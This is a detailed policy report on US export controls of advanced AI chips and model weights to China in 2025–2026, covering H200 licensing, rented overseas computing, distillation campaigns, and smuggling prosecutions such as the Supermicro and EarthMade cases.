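President Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both chips have a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the top threshold and nearly seven times the H20's.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, falls just within these limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over both, so BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to export them.

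An applicant has to meet several conditions:

- **Supply.** The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total computing power of the model shipped to China must not exceed 50% of what American customers have received since it went on sale.
- **Users.** The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, or to companies on the Entity List, and these users must not get remote access either. The applicant must describe how the Chinese customer screens its own clients, and list any remote users from China and certain other countries.
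- **Security.** The applicant must describe the physical security at the customer's site.
- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States before it leaves.

The volume cap is looser than it looks because it counts past sales to American customers. If those customers had already received two million H200s, Nvidia could in principle send a million to China immediately without selling any more in the United States.

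The laboratory can check that a chip is what the exporter says it is, but it can't check the customer. Most of what BIS knows about users will come from the Chinese buyer through an exporter that wants the sale. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of these statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule doesn't specify them.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), BIS still presumes that it will refuse licence applications for shipments to China from other countries. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China to qualify for the easier policy.

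That detour probably also helps the government collect its share of the revenue, which is up to 25% according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. The BIS rule doesn't mention a share, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the administration raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds. The government can charge a tariff when the chips arrive for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports may be easier to defend in court than a direct cut of the sales.

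Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in a BIS press release (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". White House officials had another reason, according to reports of the decision that the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. They had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, and that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If Huawei was about to match Nvidia anyway, refusing to sell the H200 would achieve little.

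The committee replied that Huawei was making up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. CloudMatrix uses 384 processors to match Nvidia's 72, which is a serious drawback for a company that can't make enough processors. The production forecast also looks too high compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips of all kinds. This part of the case for selling the H200 was therefore weak, but the other arguments for selling to China don't depend on it.

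### The foreign-subsidiary gap

In November 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to companies abroad with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. It was trying to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by, for example, setting up a subsidiary in Singapore and buying chips there. BIS said it was worried that Chinese firms would build data centres abroad and train their models in them.

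In 2025, two changes of policy left it unclear whether this requirement still applied:

1. In January, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licence requirement for upper-tier chips. BIS moved the subsidiary requirement for those chips out of its old section of the regulations and into the section with the new worldwide requirement.
2. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

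Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes uncertainty among exporters about whether BIS had suspended only the new worldwide requirement or the older subsidiary requirement as well. For lower-tier chips, the subsidiary requirement had stayed in its old section, so the uncertainty affected only the most powerful chips.

On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad without restriction. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had created a gap and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

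BIS answered two days later, on Sunday, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the subsidiary requirement had applied all along. In BIS's view, the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered only what that rule had added, and the subsidiary requirement was older. On 17 June, BIS added in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covers computers and other products that contain the chips.

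BIS probably has the better legal argument, because the requirement never left the regulations and an announcement about enforcement doesn't repeal a regulation. But an exporter who checked the old section would no longer have found these chips there. The section that listed them was part of a rule BIS had said it wouldn't enforce, and BIS took a year to explain what the announcement meant.

The confusion matters most in criminal cases, because a seller accused of acting wilfully could point to the May 2025 announcement and to officials who reportedly weren't sure themselves. In a civil case, BIS might struggle to justify a large fine for a mistake it had helped cause. Companies had warned about this kind of problem in comments on the October 2022 rule. One said that few people could fully understand the rule and that many firms would not know whether they were complying, but BIS disagreed.

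Sales through this gap differ from diversion because a subsidiary could give its real name and use the chips where it said it would. If BIS is right, these were unlicensed exports and the sellers are liable, but if BIS had in fact suspended the requirement, the sellers did only what it had said it would tolerate. There is no public figure for how many chips companies sold this way.

The guidance did little about chips that had already arrived. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* explains that genuine data centre operators may keep using these chips until BIS says otherwise, even if they received them without a valid licence. The guidance also points readers to the rules on voluntary self-disclosure, which seems to invite sellers to report past sales. But a seller who honestly believed that no licence was necessary may see nothing to report, and a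 seller who knew that one was necessary can now plausibly claim to have believed the same.

BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access, according to Morrison Foerster. Under the January policy, BIS would still review an application to export an H200 to a company in Shenzhen case by case, but would presume denial if the same chip were going to that company's subsidiary in Singapore.

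### The 879,868 approved chips

The law normally requires BIS to keep licence applications confidential, so the public rarely learns how many chips it approves. An exception allows disclosure if secrecy would harm the national interest, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee used it on 19 November 2026. The released records show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026).

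It is easy to misread that number as 879,000 chips that Nvidia sold to the Chinese military. In fact:

- The records count approvals, not sales.
- They cover AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200.
- Most of the chips were for companies that the committee did not name as having military links.

The committee highlighted four buyers on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). These 272,000 chips make up 31% of the total.

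Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told the committee Nvidia had sold none by 24 February. On 11 May, BIS's records still marked the licences "approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler testified that shipments had begun but there had been "very few", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which cites Reuters.

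Sales then seem to have picked up. In November, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The analyst Patrick Moorhead blamed the low sales on Beijing, which he said had not authorised imports. If he is right, China's government blocked more of the approved chips than American officials did.

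Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said licensing had taken more than half a year and the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". The company said the shipments it made were legal and authorised by BIS. The Commerce Department said it had followed the January rule, which puts extra security requirements on applicants. BIS added that several agencies take part in each decision and that Congress had also received information about refusals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were necessary, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

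Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny". McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list were to get more than 30% of the chips, and doubted that Commerce had carried out a serious security review.

The approvals may have been lawful. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and doesn't itself forbid exports. The January rule excludes military users as BIS defines them, and a company on the Pentagon's list may not meet that definition. The Pentagon also added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. Still, it is odd for one department to license sales to companies that another accuses of working with China's military. The January rule also relies largely on applicants to confirm that the chips are not for military use.

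BIS allowed about a quarter of the chips that companies asked for. Nvidia had applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, cited the approval rate as evidence of a real process and called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

The approvals are small relative to Nvidia's business but look much larger relative to China's chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that the 879,868 approved chips have at least as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make this year. If they had all arrived, licensed sales would have added as much to China's supply as a 4% leak through smuggling.

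The records also suggest that some licensed chips may have been at risk of diversion. In its applications, Nvidia named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that committee chairman Brian Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Several applications also named Aivres, the Inspur subsidiary that reportedly kept supplying Chinese users. It isn't clear whether BIS approved any sales through these firms. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application.

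## Model weights and computing rented from abroad

A Chinese company can benefit from American chips without importing any. It can rent them in a Malaysian data centre or obtain the weights of a model that someone else trained on them. It can also ask that model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. US export rules now restrict large rentals, but they have no specific control on weights and barely cover a model's answers.

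### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

A model's weights are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

Producing a file of model weights is much harder than copying it, because someone who copies the file avoids all the computation needed to train the model. The US government once set its threshold for controlling weights at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, training a model at the threshold would take 10,000 H100s roughly 290 days.

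In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule applied to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers keep the weights private. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights almost anywhere, with an exception for companies based in the United States and some close allies. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad on controlled American chips.

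The rule exempted published weights, no matter how much computing it took to train them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because a buyer who was denied a closed model could download a more powerful open one.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed 4E091, the entry for model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

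As of December 2026, no entry on the US control list specifically covers model weights. Some general rules probably still apply, because unpublished weights from the United States are likely to count as software or technology subject to the EAR. An American lab would probably need a licence to send its weights to Huawei, which is on the Entity List, or to anyone in Iran. It could probably sell them to an unlisted start-up in Hangzhou without a licence.

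### Is a control on weights worth having?

The main argument for controlling exports of model weights is consistency, since it is odd to require a licence for the chips that train a model but not for the finished model. A control would also fill a gap in criminal law. Prosecutors can already charge an employee who steals weights with trade secret theft, but that charge doesn't apply to an owner who decides to sell them abroad.

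Few leading American labs want to sell their weights to a Chinese rival, and anyone stealing them would not apply for a licence. The January 2025 rule would mostly have affected companies that run their own models on servers abroad, because copying weights to a data centre in Brazil, for example, is an export.

Export controls would also be harder to enforce for model weights than for chips. A rack of AI servers can weigh more than a tonne, and the exporter has to declare it to customs. A terabyte file of weights can cross a border in a little over two hours on an ordinary one-gigabit connection, without leaving a customs record. The best evidence of the transfer would be in the lab's own network logs.

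Labs can slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same file would take about nine days to copy, which gives security staff more time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, along with other protections aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim these measures would stop the most capable state-backed hackers.

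Published weights limit what any control could achieve. The EAR generally don't cover published software and technology, so an American company can legally post its weights online for anyone to download, including people in China. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so keeping closed weights secret protects a lead of roughly that length, plus whatever the labs have built but not released.

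Training compute is also a poor proxy for what a model can do. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of weights active for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold, yet V3 competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. At the recent pace, the compute used in the largest training runs grows nearly 18-fold in two years, so a limit meant for exceptional models soon covers ordinary ones. The defence of such thresholds is that a developer can estimate training compute before it starts, but can test a model's abilities only later, and experts often disagree about what the tests mean.

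Chip controls also reduce the value of stolen weights. A thief could run a copy of a trillion-weight model on one server with eight H200s, but serving millions of users would take thousands of chips. A control on weights would probably have done more to make labs take security seriously than to catch anyone.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers to a large set of questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, taught smaller models to reason using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. A lab can do the same with a rival's model if it can get enough answers from it.

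American companies have accused Chinese labs of distilling their models on a large scale. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this, and told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that the attempts were continuing. Google reported the same month that one campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning.

Anthropic gave the most detail, also in February 2026. It said three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

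- MiniMax held more than 13 million.
- Moonshot held more than 3.4 million.
- DeepSeek held more than 150,000.

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread their requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

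These numbers are small compared with the data used to train a whole model. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16.5 million exchanges would come to 33 billion tokens, or 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on this scale can't replace ordinary training, but it could help a lot with particular skills, because MiniMax allegedly collected 16 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to fine-tune its smaller models. Anthropic said the campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

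The evidence comes almost entirely from the accusers. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the labs it accused using network addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies, and outsiders can't easily check that work. Anthropic also competes with those labs and supports stricter chip controls. The figures count questions asked, so they don't show how much the answers improved anyone's model.

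Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a lab still needs chips to collect another model's answers at scale and train on them. But if distillation lets a lab reach the same quality with less computing power of its own, a chip shortage holds it back less. Both effects are probably real, and distillation may partly explain why Chinese models lag by surprisingly little.

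Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, usually breaks the provider's terms of service. It isn't clearly an export violation, since the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't generally treat a chatbot's answer as a controlled item. A company that discovers distillation can close the accounts or sue, but it may have no export offence to report.

### Who has to tell the government

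Officials can sometimes detect hacking through their own intelligence work, but in most other cases they depend on reports from companies that may prefer to keep quiet. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from an employee forum. The company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, according to a July 2024 New York Times report. OpenAI's executives reportedly believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and that no customer data had been stolen.

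A cooperative company can help prosecutors prove a case in court. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while working with Chinese companies. Much of the evidence was about activity on Google's own systems.

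The EAR impose no general duty on a company to report its own violation, let alone a theft it has suffered. Other laws do require some reports:

| Legal duty | Who must report | Would it cover a secret theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, revoked in January 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, to the Commerce Department | Partly. They had to say who held the weights and how they protected them |
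| California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026 | Developers of models above the same threshold, to the state's emergency office within 15 days | Only if the theft led to death or injury |
| US securities rules | Listed companies, to investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material | Only if it matters enough to investors |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office, within five days for serious security breaches under the code | Yes, if the developer has signed the code |

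None of these duties is aimed at distillation. If a foreign intelligence service copied an American lab's weights and nobody was hurt, the lab might have to tell EU officials within five days, but no American export rule would require it to tell BIS.

Mandatory reporting would cover only the thefts a lab detects, and a strict duty to report could discourage labs from looking too hard. But under the present arrangement, officials cannot tell whether a year without reported thefts means that none occurred or that labs did not disclose them.

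### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies were still renting chips abroad in early November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays accounts from three unnamed people that the companies were trying to reserve capacity before Washington tightened its rules.

The new rule took effect on 19 November. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order now requires it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the rule narrows, but does not entirely overturn, BIS's old position that renting out computing power is not an export. BIS still licenses the movement or changed use of hardware, and it now asks who will use that hardware over a network. Some news summaries describe the rule, not quite accurately,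 as treating remote access as an export.

Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million across all the chips involved. BIS reviews applications case by case.

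An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. Newer Blackwell chips have more than twice the TPP, so a few hundred are enough.

Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- **Linked sites.** Data centres count as one if their operators network them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole.
- **Changes of use.** If a data centre starts giving Chinese companies significant computing power after it receives the chips, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it was not party to the original sale.
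- **Foreign-made servers.** The usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content doesn't apply.
- **Existing customers.** Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

That last threat is weaker than it may sound. A data centre that keeps serving the same tenants with chips it already owns may not be exporting or transferring anything, which could explain why BIS threatens its future chip supply instead of threatening to fine it.

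The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS says they don't pose the same security threat. But a tenant can use the same chips to rank videos and then to train a language model, and only the tenant and perhaps the operator would know.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The requirement doesn't apply if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports on the sales. The reports are monthly, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). This is one of the few places where the chip rules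 require regular reporting instead of relying on voluntary disclosure, although sellers are likely to report more reliably on where the chips went than on who rents them.

BIS also threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, and tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.

### An example from Malaysia

If a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H200s for a new data centre in Johor, the seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, whoever the data centre's tenants are.

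The company then agrees to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI lab. Their combined TPP is 1,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 million. That is above the 12 million threshold, so the company also needs a licence because of who the tenant is. If the company had an American parent, the requirement based on destination would no longer apply, but the one based on the tenant still would.

| Owner and use of the data centre | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of Chinese users? |
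|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner, only Malaysian tenants | Yes | No |
| Malaysian owner, 1,000 H200s for a Chinese lab | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian owner, 1,000 H200s recommending products for a Chinese retailer | Yes | No |
| American owner, 1,000 H200s for a Chinese lab | No, if the seller files reports | Yes |
| American owner, 700 H200s for a Chinese lab | No, if the seller files reports | No |

If the Malaysian company began with local tenants and took on the Chinese lab in 2028, it would need a licence then, even though no chip had moved. If it put 500 of the lab's chips in Johor and 500 in Kuala Lumpur, they would count together if the two sites operated as one.

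The lab could instead rent 700 H200s from each of five unrelated companies. Each rental would be under the limit, and none of the companies would necessarily know about the others. The lab would have 3,500 chips with a combined TPP of about 55 million, more than four times the limit. The lab would struggle to use them for one large training run without linking the sites, but it could easily run finished models on them.

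Even a single cluster just below the limit is useful. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s. A cluster of 757 H200s would take about five months to do the same training, and more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The limit should therefore stop Chinese labs from training their largest models in any one foreign data centre, but they could still train smaller models there.

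All of this also depends on the seller and operator knowing who the tenant is, and the lab could conceal that by renting through a Singaporean shell company.

### Objections and early effects

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS their formal objections. Morrison Foerster says the 12 million limit and the method of adding up linked sites are key points to contest. There is also some doubt about how to count computing power, because BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". A cautious operator would therefore add all its Chinese customers together.

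The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals "contestable". Any company that relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a good defence against a charge of wilful violation and little reason to report its old contracts.

BIS also did not write the rule itself, which is unusual. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before. BIS staff will still have to interpret the rule for exporters and enforce it.

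Other critics think the rule leaves too much open. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A chip sold by an American company to a data centre in Texas is never exported, so an export rule doesn't cover it. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese labs may train their models at home and run them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would suit them if they can get enough chips at home for training, because many small rented clusters are good enough for running models.

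The rule's early effects have been larger than its text suggests. Downing reported that before the rule came out, Nvidia had told its cloud partners to rent no more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that after it came out, some sellers of Nvidia chips refused to supply any cloud company that would rent even part of the resulting capacity to Chinese customers. The rule allows smaller rentals, but sellers can't easily monitor their customers' tenants and may find it safer to rule out all rentals to Chinese customers.

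Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro told customers in Southeast Asia they could not ship servers already on order, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may be paused while companies apply for licences. China has threatened countermeasures.

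Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have also gone up for resale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month. Both suggest that the rule has cut Chinese demand for rented chips, at least for now. But unrented chips also tempt smugglers. Reselling the chips within Malaysia now generally requires a licence unless the buyer is American-owned, which may help explain why Asian data centres are seeking American buyers.

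### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS control a foreign person's use of restricted technology over a network, much as it controls exports of the technology itself. BIS would no longer need a shipment or a change in how a data centre uses its chips in order to act. It could write rules for Chinese customers of data centres in Texas as well as Johor, and critics would have a weaker case that it had stretched a law about goods to cover a service.

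The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

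## How chips have been smuggled to China, and how smugglers are prosecuted

Chinese companies that can't legally buy or rent enough American chips sometimes buy smuggled ones. In the main cases US prosecutors have brought since 2025, the defendants allegedly bought chips or servers through ordinary sales and lied about where the goods were going.

### The usual route

Court documents describe much the same steps from one case to the next:

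1. A company in the United States, or in a country where the sale needs no licence, orders the servers.
2. The buyer tells the seller that it will use the servers itself, or names some other acceptable user, and may forge documents to support the story.
3. Somebody changes the labels or moves the servers into plain boxes, so that carriers and customs officers won't recognise them.
4. A freight company takes them to mainland China or Hong Kong.

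Until November 2026, the first step was easy in much of Southeast Asia because a smuggler with a front company there usually had to deceive only the seller. Under the new licence requirements for Malaysia and its neighbours, the smuggler must also deceive BIS, unless the front company has a genuine American parent.

The second and third steps tend to produce the best evidence. A false statement about the end user appears in a document that someone wrote and sent, and smugglers have difficulty explaining why a warehouse that should contain a thousand servers is empty.

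### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men connected to the server maker Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment doesn't name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns it.

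The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. It also alleges that Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, then on to Company-1, and that a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

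Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no figure for the rest of the period. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods. The smugglers may have been rushing to beat the AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May deadline, after which sales to Southeast Asia would have needed a licence.

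If each server cost between $300,000 and $500,000 and held eight chips, $510 million would have bought roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips. That is more than ten times the number of H200s a foreign data centre can now use to serve Chinese companies without a licence.

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

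For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. They reused some for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for that visit by loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the replicas. An inspector who counted boxes and read serial numbers might not have detected the replicas without trying to switch one on.

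On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, in a new version of the indictment. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the group diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based data centre operator, and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide the real buyers' identities. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

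The new indictment also quotes text messages, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass Supermicro's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July, a month after Nvidia stopped sales to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to order 256 more servers.

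Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which might affect his defence. Chang and Shao are still at large.

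Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme and that it was working with investigators. The subpoena may mean that prosecutors are still investigating the company, or only that they want its records.

The weak point of the alleged scheme was the storage in Southeast Asia. Company-1 repeatedly had to convince visiting auditors and officials that it still had servers that were gone, and the preparations for one visit produced the most damaging evidence in the case.

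### The arrest in California

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the 38-year-old owner of EarthMade Computer, a small technology supplier near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. He allegedly bought them through EarthMade, sent them through Malaysia and Singapore, and filed documents that named permissible users and destinations.

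Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Customers normally pay shipping companies to move goods, so a shipping company that pays for goods on this scale is probably acting for somebody else. In one deal, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, the $300 million in the alleged scheme would buy nearly 1,100 servers.

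Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate the export laws, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money, according to the Department of Justice's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Smuggled to China* (2026). In it, a senior official said the indictment also described dummy servers staged to mislead inspectors. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official alleged that Lui had sold the servers to the Chinese government. The charges don't depend on this allegation, because an unlicensed sale to a private Chinese company would also be illegal.

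Supermicro had a compliance team for the defendants to deceive, whereas the alleged smuggler in the EarthMade case owned the exporter. EarthMade's suppliers had less reason to ask where the servers would end up, because they were selling to a company in California and such sales need no export licence.

The scheme left a trail of payments and false paperwork, but prosecutors have not said what first drew their attention to it. The last alleged shipment was in 2024, nearly two years before the arrest, and the servers are presumably still running in China.

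### Operation Gatekeeper and the Florida case

In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025, investigators stopped some chips before they left the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had already pleaded guilty that October. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that disguised the goods and their destination. More than $50 million of their funding came from China.

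Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Gong and others allegedly bought chips through intermediaries who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a company that didn't exist, and the export papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and told them not to mention China.

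The scheme was most vulnerable during relabelling because that took place in the United States, where federal agents could search the warehouses. They seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due for sentencing in February 2026. Yuan faced up to 20 years and Gong up to ten.

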